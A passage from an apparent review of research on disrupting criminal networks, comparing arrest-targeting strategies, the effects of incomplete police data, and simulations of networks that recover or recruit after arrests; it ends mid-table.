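A modular network is vulnerable to the removal of people who connect its communities. The researchers used an algorithm to divide the network into communities, then deleted people who had ties to other communities, starting with those highest in betweenness. Removing 198 people, or 2% of the total, separated the communities from one another. Breaking up the network by random removal would have required removing about 80%. Ranking everyone in the network by betweenness and recalculating after each arrest also required removing only about 2%, but the calculation took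 far longer. Speed matters because the full database has grown to more than 166,000 people.

da Cunha and Gonçalves suspect that many of the bridges are accountants, lawyers and money changers who work for several groups. They had no names or occupations to check this against. Their example is Brazil's Car Wash scandal, in which a drug trafficking investigation led police to a black-market money changer who laundered cash both for drug lords and for a vast federal corruption scheme. If the bridges are mostly people like him, arresting them could hurt many groups at once.

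The 2% figure is still less impressive than it sounds. The algorithm found 91 communities averaging about 109 people each, so cutting every bridge could leave many large groups intact. Nobody runs the network as a single organisation, either. Separating a gang of bank robbers from a ring of smugglers fragments the network, but both groups may carry on as before.

### Position or role

The experiments so far choose people by their position in the network, which researchers call social capital targeting. Human capital targeting chooses people for their scarce skills or resources, such as the chemist in a drug laboratory. *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* compares the two approaches in the Montagna networks. The researchers ranked members by degree, betweenness or closeness (how near a person is to everyone else). They also simulated arrests of people in three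 roles: entrepreneurs, who helped the clans win public contracts; soldiers, who carried out beatings and robberies; and caporegimes, mid-level bosses who each command a crew of soldiers. Within each role, they removed the best connected people first.

Targeting people by their position in the network broke up both networks after about 20 arrests, and choosing them by betweenness worked best. Targeting caporegimes was the only role-based strategy that came close. The paper is inconsistent on whether arresting soldiers or entrepreneurs was any better than arresting people at random.

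The success of targeting caporegimes may have little to do with their role. The researchers ranked all members by degree, or number of ties, and noted where the caporegimes fell in the ranking. They then created artificial networks with a similar structure and removed the nodes at the same places in the ranking. This worked about as well as targeting the caporegimes themselves, which the researchers took as a sign that they had correctly located the caporegimes in the model. But nodes in an artificial network have no roles, so if removing them does the same damage, the number of ties is enough to explain it.

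The test was also biased against human capital targeting, because measures of connectivity do not count lost output, such as the road contracts a clan could no longer win without a particular entrepreneur.

Even the roles are uncertain, which affects the conclusions. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* lists person number 47 as an ordinary member, while Jia and colleagues count the same person among the leaders. With the first set of labels, leaders fill only three of the top ten places by betweenness in the meetings network and two in the phone network, so position and leadership seem weakly related. With the second set, when Jia and colleagues' methods remove three people per raid, the first six removed include five leaders who also belong to Mafia families. The other is number 22 under every method they examined in detail, and another study of the same data identifies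 him as a pharmacist.

### When some arrests cost more than others

In a simulation, deleting any node takes the same effort, but arresting a well-guarded boss may take police years and arresting a street dealer an afternoon. Some network scientists have proposed counting the removal of a node with more ties as more effort. da Cunha and Gonçalves reject this for criminal networks, arguing that powerful and well-protected criminals are the ones police should go after. That is a reason to pursue them, but they still take more effort to arrest, and an agency with a fixed budget has to choose between one of them and several others.

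*Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* uses a genetic algorithm to search for lists of targets whose removal would shrink the largest component and who, to limit cost, are close to a police headquarters. The algorithm starts with 500 candidate lists and scores each one on both goals. It then combines parts of the best lists, makes random changes and repeats the process for 500 generations. One version adds the two scores with equal weight. The other keeps a range of compromises, each of which could improve on one goal only by doing worse on the other.

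They compared the results with the real operation, using 41 arrests in each case:

| Choice of 41 targets | Share of largest component left | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual arrests | 0.093 | 76.7 |
| Betweenness, recomputed | 0.041 | 81.5 |
| Genetic algorithm, scores added | 0.053 | 57.3 |
| Genetic algorithm, range of compromises | 0.052 | 74.3 |

The algorithm that added the scores fragmented the network slightly less but greatly reduced the distance. The data contain no addresses, so the researchers placed the suspects and the police headquarters at random. The experiment shows that the algorithm can balance two goals, but it does not measure how much travel the Italian police could have saved.

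The comparison also reflects less badly on the actual arrests than it first appears to. Forty-one people are more than 40% of either network, and removing that many leaves very little, whatever the method. The largest component started with around 85 people and was left with about eight after the actual arrests, compared with three or four when targets were ranked by betweenness. Investigators also had to build cases that would stand up in court, which the algorithms did not. With few arrests, when the choice of targets matters most, ranking by centrality fragmented the networks more than either genetic algorithm did.

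Others have questioned the measure of success. Kansal and Sen (2025), in *Identification of Authoritative Nodes and Dismantling of Illicit Networks*, worked with a large American police department on human trafficking and noticed that officers often disagreed with the standard measures about how strong a network was. They set out to build a measure that matched human judgement. About 50 people looked at drawings of some 150 artificial networks and eight real ones, and rated the strength of each. The researchers then fitted a formula to most of the ratings of artificial networks:

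strength = Σ i × w(i) × c(i)

Here c(i) is the number of components with i members, and the weight w(i) is the perceived strength of a component of that size. The best target is the person whose removal lowers the total most.

In six of the eight real networks, the new measure picked the same person as most of the participants. Minimizing the size of the largest remaining component matched their choice in three networks, and maximizing the number of components matched it in four. For pairs of targets, the new measure agreed with the most popular choice in only three networks, and each of the older measures agreed in two.

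Kansal and Sen do not say that any of the participants were police officers, so the ratings may reflect how a drawing looks to a layperson. Under the fitted weights, a component of four people contributes 4.9 to the total and a component of five only 2.8. This implies that a gang becomes weaker by gaining a member, which looks like noise in the ratings. More fundamentally, agreement with human judgement doesn't make the judgement correct, though it is useful for a tool that officers have to trust.

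### From a deleted node to an arrest

These experiments show where a given map is weak. The same arrests would weaken the group itself only if the map were close to complete, and police rarely have such a map. In the Montagna investigation, Italian law let police tap a suspect's phone for at most 40 days, with an extension of up to 20, and Mafia leaders avoided phones. A single missing tie may be what would hold the network together after an arrest, so a simulation on a partial map can overstate the damage. Gaps in the map can also put the wrong people at the top of the ranking.

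Da Cunha and Gonçalves treat imprisonment as cutting only some of a person's ties. They argue that a convicted trafficker may lose his drug contacts but keep his corrupt ones, and may make new contacts in prison. They reserve deletion for death or genuine rehabilitation. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* points out that deleting a node generally does more damage than cutting a tie, because all of the node's ties go with it. The difference was small in the sparse Brazilian network, where cutting 494 ties, or 2.5% of the total, separated the communities about as well as deleting 198 people.

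In a simulation where the network does not react, nobody takes over an arrested person's job or contacts, so a courier who is easy to replace counts for as much as an irreplaceable one with the same ties. Some newer methods try to correct for this. *UniqueRank* (2025), for example, looks for nodes that are both important and hard to replace. Simulations that let the network repair itself test the effect of replacement more directly.

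da Cunha and Gonçalves defend the fixed map on the grounds that a network needs time to recover. If police strike again before it has done so, they face nearly the same network as before and can treat it as static. Two raids in the same week might meet this condition. A typical campaign against the Mafia would not, since by Agreste and colleagues' account investigators spend years gathering evidence before they arrest anyone, while the clans adapt almost at once.

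## Tests of targeting with missing or outdated data

To find out how much missing data matters, researchers take a network they treat as complete and hide part of it. They choose targets from the visible part and measure how far arresting those people would break up the whole network.

### Missing people and wrong ties

Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in garbage out*, ran this test on four real networks, including one from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. They compared nine ways of ranking targets. Six were centrality measures, including degree and betweenness, two were faster search methods, and the ninth was FINDER, a machine-learning system trained to break up artificial networks.

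| Network | People | Ties | Average ties per person | Degree centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York cocaine ring | 28 | 40 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
| Madrid train bombers | 17 | 63 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| 'Ndrangheta | 139 | 1,470 | 21.2 | 0.37 |
| London youth gang | 54 | 315 | 11.7 | 0.26 |

Degree centralisation is 0 if everyone has the same number of ties and 1 for a star network. The New York figure implies a hub with ties to 24 of the other 27 members.

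The researchers deleted people in ranked order and plotted the size of the largest connected component against the share of people removed. Their score is the area under that curve. Like R in the previous section, it is lower when the arrests do more damage. If each arrest cut off only the person arrested, the score would be 0.5. With complete data, the average over all nine rankings was 0.108 for the New York ring and 0.332 for the 'Ndrangheta network. Part of this difference may come from the records, since some ties come from mob conferences, which, like shared offences, can link everyone who took part.

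To simulate missing people, Yeung and colleagues kept a random share of each network's members and chose targets only from those. They repeated this a thousand times for each ranking method and each level of completeness. Scores rose almost linearly with the share of members missing. In the 'Ndrangheta network, each 10% of members missing added about 0.07, so missing 20% would raise the average score from 0.33 to roughly 0.47. The researchers concluded that 20% missing data can severely weaken even the leading methods, and that police would need near-complete knowledge of decentralised networks like this one and the London gang to dismantle them.

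Centralised networks were still easier to break up when data were missing. In the New York ring, if 20% of members are missing from the data at random, the hub still appears four times out of five, and he will usually stand out even if some of his contacts are missing. Otherwise, the data omit the most important target.

Wrong ties did much less harm. The researchers added, deleted or redirected ties for a chosen share of the members, again generating a thousand versions per setting. Altering one tie per person barely changed the results. Adding several false ties per person raised the New York score by about 0.06 at most and the London score by less than 0.01.

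However, leaving people off the map is a more severe test than getting their ties wrong. A missing person cannot be targeted and goes on holding the network together, whereas everyone stays on the list when only the ties are wrong. One wrong tie is also a small error for an 'Ndrangheta member with 21 ties. *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack* (2014) compares the two kinds of error more evenly, by setting missing ties against the same number of false ones. In networks with randomly placed ties, missing ties weakened an attack more than false ones did. Scale-free networks, which have a few large hubs, were much less sensitive to moderate errors of either kind.

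An incomplete map can still be useful to police, because a ranking can lose much of its effectiveness and still be the best one available. Yeung and colleagues compare partial data with complete data, which police cannot choose to have. *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data* (2020) compares different strategies on the same partial data, for the related but different problem of whom to vaccinate in an epidemic. Vaccinating the people with the most recorded contacts remained best in most cases. It fell behind other methods only when a very large share of the data was missing. One of those methods is vaccinating random acquaintances of random people, which tends to reach popular people without a map.

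### Why police data are not missing at random

Yeung and colleagues hid people at random, but the gaps in police data depend on how the police investigate. When police tap a phone, they hear all the calls its owner makes on it, but they hear the people at the other end only when those people talk to a tapped phone. As a result, people under surveillance tend to look central.

In the network of seven from the first section, A, B and C know one another, and D is the only link to E, F and G. If the police tap only A's phone, they record A's calls with B and C but don't learn that B and C also talk to each other. On the resulting map of three people, A has the most ties and is the only broker, although arresting A would leave everyone else in the full network connected. The map omits D, whose arrest would split the network in half.

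More people drop out as a case moves through the courts. Berlusconi (2012), in *Do all the pieces matter*, followed this in Operation Oversize, an investigation of an 'Ndrangheta group in northern Italy that ran from 2000 to 2006. The wiretap records contained 182 people and 247 ties, the arrest warrant 146 people and 189 ties, and the judgment 89 people and 114 ties. (The paper's table gives 106 ties for the judgment, but its percentages match 114.) The people who dropped out were mostly marginal. In the wiretap records, those missing from the judgment had 1.1 ties on average and never more than three, while those who remained averaged 4.4.

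Berlusconi then simulated the same kind of loss in Oversize and four other wiretap networks, two of drug importers and two of stolen-car exporters. She removed between 5% and 50% of the people, with a higher chance of removal for those with few ties, and repeated each setting a thousand times. Even with half the people removed, the person with the most ties in the reduced network was among the top three in the full network in practically every run. For betweenness, this held in at least 86% of runs.

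Identifying the single highest-scoring person was harder. In Oversize, where two people had similarly high scores, the reduced map ranked the right person first in only 27% of runs by degree and 5% by betweenness. The overlap between the true and apparent top tenths of each network also fell as more people were missing from the map, but mostly because a smaller network has a smaller top tenth. With half of Oversize missing, the top tenth is nine people instead of 18, and nearly all nine belonged to the original 18.

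These results look far more reassuring than those of Yeung and colleagues, partly because Berlusconi tested whether the same people stay at the top of the list, while Yeung and colleagues tested whether arresting the people on the list breaks up the network. The studies also differ in who is missing from the data, since courts discard people with few ties, while random deletion removes hubs and couriers at the same rate.

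Berlusconi's test also treats the wiretap records as a complete record of the network. Researchers who have only the court judgment can therefore take some reassurance from it, but they can learn little from it about people the police never recorded. Berlusconi notes that the best-connected members may be the most active ones, or just those whose phones the police tapped. In Oversize, members with more ties were more likely to be arrested, which fits both explanations because a tap also produces the evidence for an arrest.

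### Formal rank and centrality

Careful leaders create the opposite bias by looking less important than they are. Yeung and colleagues found that leaders can deliberately lower their apparent centrality, and that doing so can also make a centralised network harder to break up.

Calderoni and Superchi (2019), in *The Nature of Organized Crime Leadership*, measured how visible real leaders were in four large 'Ndrangheta investigations. They identified 70 leaders independently of the network, using police recordings of suspects discussing in detail who held which office. Most were bosses and deputy bosses of local groups. All 70 appeared in the records of meetings, but 16 (23%) were absent from the phone networks. Twelve of those 16 came from a single investigation, Operation Crimine, where half the leaders were missing from the phone network.

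The leaders who did use phones took part, on average, in five times as many calls as other people, and their betweenness was nearly ten times as high. The gap was wider at meetings, where leaders had eight times the attendance and 18 times the betweenness. Calderoni and Superchi suggest that a boss can delegate phone calls but can hardly skip a summit, a wedding or a funeral, because attending is part of being a boss.

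Even so, individual leaders were difficult to identify. Statistical models using centrality, the number of events attended and whether a person faced a mafia charge identified on average about 9% of leaders from phone data and 27% from meeting data. In one phone network, the best model did only slightly better than choosing at random. Leaders varied widely around the averages, with some calling constantly and others hardly at all, and many non-leaders were busy too. Meeting data are probably the better starting point for finding bosses, though the models would still miss most of them.

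Other studies differ on whether leaders are central. Agreste and colleagues identified the leaders in their Sicilian network of shared crimes with help from police officers, and found that these leaders had the fewest ties. Calderoni (2012), in *The structure of drug trafficking mafias*, also found that high-status 'Ndrangheta members were not the most central. Carlo Morselli found that higher-status members of the Hells Angels in Quebec had fewer direct contacts than those below them but higher betweenness.

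Studies disagree partly because they define leaders differently. Calderoni's *Strategic positioning in mafia networks* compared several definitions in two 'Ndrangheta cocaine groups. A person's task and his place in the hierarchy described by the court were both closely associated with centrality and with accusation and arrest. Social status within the group had little to do with any of these. The court's account of the hierarchy is not fully independent evidence, because it came from the same investigation as the network data and Calderoni had little means of checking it.

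A ranking based on phone calls is therefore better at finding the people who organise shipments than the people whom members respect or obey. That may suit police who want to stop the next shipment. If they want to remove the leadership, high centrality is weak evidence that someone is a leader, and low centrality does not rule someone out.

### How long a target list stays accurate

An accurate ranking can also become outdated before the police use it. Catlin and colleagues studied this in Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a group that smuggled cocaine and hashish. Over 612 days from November 2008, the police recorded 1,344 calls and meetings among 128 people. In June 2009 they arrested one of the main traffickers, number 3 in the data, but kept watching the others for another year.

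Catlin and colleagues calculated everyone's importance over 100 days of contacts, then moved the window forward by a week and calculated it again. They used a version of Katz centrality that accounts for the order of contacts. An algorithm then sorted people into three groups by how their importance changed. The first group, sixteen coordinators, remained important for most of the investigation. The second started out fairly important and became less so, and the third became important partway through.

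They compared these groups with an ordinary ranking based on all 612 days at once. Of the ten people with the most ties, six were steady coordinators, three had faded and one had become prominent only after the June arrest. The top ten by betweenness also included six steady coordinators, along with two people who had faded and two who had risen. By either measure, four of the ten apparent key players held their positions for only part of the time.

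The people whose role shrank included associates of number 3, and his wife and two sons, who had worked with him. Two buyers who had helped pay for cocaine also became less involved around the time that police seized drugs. From October 2009, the nephew of another leading trafficker began arranging purchases and sales between his uncle and a third man, filling a gap that others had left. A list drawn up in spring 2009 and used at the end of that year would probably have included several people who no longer mattered much, and left out the nephew. It would still have been right about most of the coordinators, such as a man in Spain who connected the suppliers there with the Italian traffickers throughout. Only four of the 16 coordinators had high status in the group.

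Simulations that combine all the ties from an investigation into one map have the same problem. Ties from December 2008 and June 2010 can form a path on such a map even if the person in the middle lost touch with one contact before meeting the other. Simulated arrests may then cut routes whose ties never all existed at the same time.

Some of the changes may be artifacts of the surveillance, because members of such groups often avoid the phone after an arrest or a seizure. Someone who seems less active may only have become more careful. Catlin and colleagues do not claim that the June arrest caused the changes, since the group was also losing drugs to seizures in the same period.

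They also added possible ties between known members to test how much missed contacts could change their rankings. The ranking based on the whole period stayed fairly stable until they had altered about 20% of the network. The rankings that followed people over time were less certain, especially when the added ties involved people the police had not directly watched. The test added no new people, so it does not cover missing people, the kind of gap that did the most damage in the experiments of Yeung and colleagues.

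Catlin and colleagues suggest considering whether a person's rank is rising or falling, as well as the current rank. Police could arrest people who are becoming more important and approach those who are losing importance as possible informants. This requires frequent updates, which depend on recent data. In Operation Cicala, the file contains no contact between any two members on 185 of the 612 days, so a ranking based on only the last few days would often have used very little data.

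## Simulated arrests on networks that replace lost members

After the police arrest D, the sole link between the two halves of the seven-member network, C and E can reconnect the halves by contacting each other directly. The average distance between members then falls from 2.19 steps, with D in place, to 1.80.

D was close to everybody, so leaving D out of the average does not explain the fall. Among the other six people, the average distance drops even further, from 2.40 to 1.80, because messages between the two groups no longer make an extra stop at D. Global efficiency, which counts pairs with no path between them as zero, falls from 0.61 to 0.40 on the day of the arrest, a loss of about a third, but a month later it has risen to 0.69. Whether a researcher reports a loss or a gain therefore depends on when they measure the network.

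The result depends on who takes over. If any of the six remaining members inherits D's contacts, the network becomes two triangles joined by one tie. If C and E recruit an outsider to link them, the network returns to its old shape and its average distance of 2.19. A simulation that fills vacancies from within will therefore tend to produce tighter networks, partly because they have fewer members.

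Suppose the police repeatedly arrest the person with the highest betweenness, and after each arrest two of that person's contacts form a link that keeps the network connected.

| Arrests so far | Members left, all connected | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.00 |

Two of the main simulations of networks that repair themselves reached apparently opposite conclusions, and they measured success differently. By average distance between members, the network improves with every arrest until only two people remain, even though the falling number of members indicates steady progress by the police.

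### A cannabis network in the Netherlands

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated arrests in a Dutch cannabis network whose remaining members could find replacements. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) describes how they mapped the network. They combined two sets of police data covering January 2008 to January 2012. One contained intelligence on organised crime, including informants' accounts and reports from closed cases, and the other contained arrest records from the same region. The combined network spanned several criminal markets, so they removed everyone who had no part in growing cannabis.

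They then worked out the network's value chain, the sequence of roles an illegal business needs to make and sell its product. Many well-connected people filled some of these roles, so the network could easily replace any one of them. Coordinators and the owners of growshops, which sell growing equipment, linked the roles in the chain. Specialists, such as those who tampered with the electricity supply, mattered because few others had their skills.

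Duijn and colleagues tested five ways of choosing whom to arrest. Two were based on people's position in the network (social capital), two on their role or skills (human capital), and one was random. They combined these with three rules for finding replacements. The replacement might be anyone with the right skills, the nearest such person, or the one with the most contacts.

None of the five strategies worked well, and some left the network more efficient than before. Public Safety Canada suggests that the original network had been inefficient because nothing had forced it to change, and that filling the vacancies made it reorganise.

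"Efficient" here describes how easily members can reach one another, not how much cannabis they grow. A shorter route between the coordinator and the electrician raises output only if slow communication was limiting production. If the new electrician is less skilled, or already has another job in the network, the harvest could shrink while the efficiency score rises. The finding is good evidence that a criminal network can reconnect after losing important people, but weaker evidence that arrests help the business.

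### Exposure and early intervention

Duijn and colleagues argued that a network which becomes more efficient also becomes less secure, because its members have to search for replacements and communicate more directly. This gives police new chances to watch them and to identify who is likely to take over central roles next. Disruption could still work, but it would take a long and consistent effort, with each round of arrests exposing targets for the next.

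The secrecy score of Lindelauf and colleagues gives a rough estimate of this effect in the network of seven. In its simplest version, one detection leaves an average of 53% of the network hidden before D's arrest and 44% after the repair. Police would find a larger share of the network after the repair, but about 3.3 people in either case. The argument would be stronger if the search for a replacement also left traces, such as calls to several candidates, but the score does not account for these.

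It also assumes that the remaining members accept the extra risk. They may prefer to slow down, as members did in a case studied by Berlusconi (2021), favouring security over efficiency after police targeted the key player.

Duijn and colleagues also recommend intervening early, before a network has organised itself for maximum resilience. Public Safety Canada takes this to mean that arrests do more damage to a recently established network than to an older one. That seems plausible, because if the network of seven were new, C and E might not yet know of each other, and D's arrest could separate the two groups permanently.

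The drawback of striking early is that police usually know least about a group when it is new. In experiments by Yeung and colleagues, even the best methods of choosing targets became much less effective when members were missing from the data. But if police wait for a better map, the network may have more ways to repair itself. The right moment depends on how quickly police learn compared with how quickly members form new ties, and a simulation based on one map covering four years provides little evidence about either speed.

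### A model in which arresting brokers worked

Bright, Greenhill and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, reached a more encouraging result. They compared random arrests with five strategies. Three targeted people by their position in the network, using degree, betweenness, or membership in a cut-set, a group whose joint removal splits the network. The fourth targeted people with money, and the fifth targeted people with precursor chemicals, the ingredients for making drugs. They ran every strategy on a network that could adapt and on one that could not.

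Arresting the people with the highest betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps, and results varied relatively little between runs. Arresting the people with money came second overall. This team therefore found a clear best strategy, while the other found that nothing worked well against a network that replaces its members.

The rule for replacing people may account for much of the difference. Dietzenbacher (2022), in *Criminal Network Disruption*, a master's thesis that reuses the method of Bright and colleagues, sets it out in detail:

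1. The police arrest one person.
2. The simulation checks whether each connected group still has every resource the trade requires, such as money, premises and chemicals. A group that has them all carries on as it is.
3. A group that lacks something looks for a replacement in the rest of the network. Candidates must have everything the group is missing, and the one who was closest to the arrested person gets the job. The simulation breaks ties at random.
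4. Each of the arrested person's contacts links to the replacement with a probability of one half.
5. If a group still lacks a resource, it stops working and all its members leave the network.

The simulation repeats these steps until no working group remains. Suppose, for example, that D supplies the chemicals in the network of seven, F could also supply them, and every other resource is available on both sides. When the police arrest D, the group of E, F and G carries on. A, B and C have no chemicals, so they turn to F. Half the time, C makes contact with F and the six remaining people form one network again. Otherwise the contact fails and A, B and C drop out, so a single arrest has removed four of the seven.

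If each side has its own supplier, nobody looks for a replacement. The two groups then trade separately, so the network remains fragmented when measured by the number of connected groups, even though the business continues. If C and E had phoned each other, as in the earlier example, they would have restored the network every time.

### Recovery rule, network or yardstick?

The two studies also differ in what they measured. When nobody new can join, every strategy eventually destroys the network, as the table of successive arrests shows, so Bright and colleagues measured how many arrests each strategy took. Duijn and colleagues also looked at how efficient the survivors were after the arrests. Both results could be true of the same network, which could become more compact for a while and still collapse soonest when police arrest its brokers.

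Dietzenbacher's experiment suggests that the choice of outcome measure is only part of the explanation. Dietzenbacher applied the recovery rule of Bright and colleagues to Dutch police records from 2018 to 2020, and used both studies' outcome measures, including density and efficiency. The records covered 11,781 people, with a tie between any two who appeared in the same registration. Dietzenbacher selected a connected group of 70 who seemed to be mostly making and trafficking synthetic drugs, and ran each strategy on it 100 times.

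Betweenness targeting again worked best, dismantling the network in the fewest steps, fragmenting it fastest and reducing its efficiency most steeply. Efficiency had risen in the cannabis network, but it fell under this recovery rule. The rule is therefore the most likely main cause of the disagreement, because it leaves some splits unrepaired and gives others only a limited chance of repair.

The networks themselves could also explain the different results. The methamphetamine network that Bright and colleagues studied, or Dietzenbacher's group of 70, may have been more fragile than the cannabis network to begin with. Separating the two explanations would require running both recovery rules on the same networks.

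Another difference between the models, according to Dietzenbacher, is that Duijn and colleagues let the network find replacements outside as well as inside, whereas Bright and colleagues argued that criminals worried about security after an arrest would turn first to people already in the network. Descriptions of the Dutch model conflict on where its replacements came from. Either way, outside recruitment alone would not explain why a network became *more* efficient. In the network of seven, an outsider who takes D's place only restores the original distances.

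Dietzenbacher also assumed that no group could work without all nine resources on a list, which added violence and weapons to those drawn from earlier research. Thirty of the 70 people had access to drugs, but only four had premises, four had precursors and two had equipment. Under this assumption, arresting the two people with equipment would have stopped the entire network, whatever their position in it. With equipment left off the list, as in a separate set of Dietzenbacher's simulations, stopping the network this way would have taken four arrests.

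Real drug makers who lost their equipment supplier would presumably try to buy equipment elsewhere. Dietzenbacher inferred each person's resources from the role that police had recorded, so the model may also omit some people who had equipment. Human capital targeting can look very strong or quite weak in such a model, depending on which resources the researcher treats as essential and how many people hold them.

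In *The Paradox of Intervention*, van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) modelled a criminal network whose members weigh risk against profit. In their simulations, arresting the brokers, identified by their high betweenness, reduced crime at first, but the effect was temporary.

### Damage and recovery time

Duxbury and Haynie used an agent-based model to compare the initial damage and long-term effects of different strategies on a range of real criminal networks, including how long the networks took to recover. They also examined whether the best strategy depends on the kind of organisation. They warn that research based on single snapshots could have led to recommendations that overstate or understate the value of an arrest.

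A group that loses 20% of its activity for six months after an arrest loses twice as much in total as one that loses 60% for one month (1.2 months' worth of activity compared with 0.6). The second group still looks more fragile the day after the arrest.

Types of network seem to differ in how easily they break up and how quickly they recover. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparative studies in which networks built on personal contact, particularly Mafia-type organisations, were more fragile under targeted removal than decentralised or ideological ones but often recovered faster. If this holds generally, simulations on fixed networks, which cannot replace lost members, will overestimate the lasting effect of arrests on the groups that break up most easily.

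Raids had no clear advantage over single arrests in the fixed Montagna networks, but in a network that repairs itself, a raid can remove the people who would have made the repairs. If the police arrest D, wait, and then arrest C, the survivors have two chances to reconnect, and all five can end up in one network. If the police arrest C and D together, A and B lose all their contacts except each other. No survivor knows someone on both sides, and the largest component has three members.

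Da Cunha and Gonçalves proposed that police strike again before a network recovers. Police would need at least a rough estimate of how long recovery takes to do this, and da Cunha and Gonçalves had no data on that.

### The habits that rebuild a gang

*Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* (Diviák, 2024) examined what drives recovery in a real street gang. Diviák used data on the gang to estimate how its members tended to form ties, rather than writing a replacement rule by hand. He used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which treats a network as the product of many small decisions. In each step a member may add a tie, drop one or do nothing, with probabilities that depend on the estimated tendencies. His version of the model was stationary, which means it assumes that the gang's overall structure was roughly stable when police or researchers recorded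 it.

Two of these tendencies proved important: triadic closure, in which two people with a shared contact form a tie, and preferential attachment, in which people seek out those who already have many ties. Diviák simulated nine kinds of disruption and then let the gang recover under five scenarios, some of which made a tendency stronger or weaker.

In the simulations, removing the most central or highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage. Over time, the networks became more compact, as in the Dutch cannabis study. Strengthening triadic closure made them much more compact, while weakening preferential attachment made them fall apart. The study concluded that how a gang rebuilds matters more than the immediate damage from the arrests.

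The repaired network of seven shows why triadic closure has this effect. Once C and E are linked, C may introduce A to E, which shortens A's routes to E, F and G and reduces the average distance from 1.80 to 1.60. Preferential attachment instead gives isolated members an obvious person to approach. If they stop seeking out well-connected people, they may never rejoin the group.

The result suggests that police should consider how members find new contacts as well as whom to arrest. Keeping a well-known hub under visible surveillance, for instance, might make others reluctant to approach him. But Diviák changed the gang's tendencies in a simulation, which doesn't show that police could change them in practice. Visible surveillance could just as easily push members towards old friends, which would strengthen triadic closure and make the gang more tightly connected.

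### Recruits from outside

A group that can recruit outsiders has no fixed number of members for the police to arrest. *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking* (2020) examines how this affects the choice of targets in a network with several tiers. It measures the flow of illegal goods through the network, which is closer to measuring lost output than fragmentation. It compares a plan that minimises the flow immediately after the police act with one that minimises the flow that remains once the traffickers have reorganised.

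In every network tested, the plan that anticipated the reorganisation left less flow in the end than the plan that did not. Because the researchers chose it to minimise the final flow, it could at worst have tied with the other. The difference came largely from which tiers were targeted. Disrupting the lower tiers seemed to reduce the flow significantly, but the flow could rise again drastically when the network could recruit outsiders. Disrupting higher tiers worked better. This agrees with common sense about drug supply, where a street dealer is usually easier to replace than an importer, although the importer will probably take longer to catch.

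*Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) examines how far up a criminal hierarchy police should go. It simulates a group that grows by recruiting while investigators pursue its members until they reach someone with at least a set number of connections. A moderate threshold worked best. A low one presumably uses up arrests on minor members, while a very high one gives the group time to grow as the police search for a major hub. The best threshold depended on recruitment speed and network size.

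In a national drug war, the number of recruits can matter far more than the choice of targets. In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) modelled how the country's cartels gain and lose members, using a decade of data on homicides, missing people and imprisonment, and on which cartels were fighting or cooperating. In their model, a cartel grows by recruiting and shrinks through arrests and conflict with rivals. Saturation also affects its size as it grows.

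Mexico's cartels had an estimated 160,000 to 185,000 members by 2022, making them one of the country's largest employers. To avoid collapse, they had to recruit an estimated 350 to 370 people a week, or around 19,000 a year, which is roughly a tenth of their membership. Against losses on that scale, arresting a few hubs makes almost no difference to the headcount, although it might still disrupt a particular cartel.

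Prieto-Curiel and colleagues compared two policies with the current trend. One halved the rate at which cartels recruit, and the other doubled the rate at which members go to prison (described in Rojas, 2023, *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, a comment on the study). The researchers found that less recruitment could substantially reduce both violence and the size of the cartels, while more imprisonment would be followed by increases in both.

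The increase in cartel size is presumably relative to 2022, since imprisonment removes members in this model and more of it should not leave the cartels larger than they would otherwise have been. The cartels would still be growing because recruitment outpaces even the doubled arrests. If so, extra arrests could slow the growth without reversing it.

Halving recruitment and doubling imprisonment are also not equally easy, so the comparison does not settle how a government should spend its money. A state knows how to arrest people, even if it does so badly, but it is much less certain that it could keep half of all potential recruits from joining. The model tracks the number of members in each cartel and not the ties between them, so it tests mass imprisonment and cannot show whether arresting a broker would have more effect than arresting a lookout.

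AS/COA reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum's government still emphasises arrests, drug seizures and the capture of kingpins. Prieto-Curiel instead favours social and rehabilitation programmes aimed at likely recruits, along with penalties for enlisting. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where he works, violence would take three years to fall back to its already high 2012 level even if recruitment stopped entirely.

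## Simulations in which members weigh risk and profit

In simulations with simple replacement rules, anyone who can take over an arrested member's job takes it, or takes it with a fixed probability. A real trafficker might decide that the job no longer pays enough to justify the risk. Three research teams have built simulations in which people make decisions like this, including which dealer to trust, whether to buy another shipment and whether to stay in crime.

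### Buyers on a darknet drug market

*The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) models Silk Road 3.1, a drug market on the darknet, which people reach through software that hides their identity. Vendors list drugs for sale, buyers leave ratings, and the drugs arrive by post. The data cover the market's first 14 months, from January 2017, in which 7,126 buyers made 16,847 purchases from 169 vendors. Each tie in the network connects a buyer with a vendor who supplied them. Because the market's own pages listed the sales, the data avoid the usual gaps in police files.

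Some vendors were very large hubs, and a tenth of all vendors took part in 56% of the sales. When Duxbury and Haynie deleted vendors from the fixed map, removing ten left 20% of buyers without a supplier. Removing 35% of vendors, or about 59, broke up the network completely.

To let buyers respond to an attack, they used the same type of statistical model that Diviák used for a street gang. They estimated from the sales what draws buyers to vendors, and found that accumulated good ratings explain much of the biggest vendors' appeal. They then altered the data to represent an attack and simulated how the market would develop if buyers kept the same preferences. Each time a simulated buyer can act, he picks the vendor he values most, or nobody if no purchase seems worthwhile.

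They tested three kinds of attack at four levels (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and ran each combination 100 times. At the lowest level, removing the hubs achieved the least:

| Attack at the 20% level | People removed | Change in purchases |
|---|---|---|
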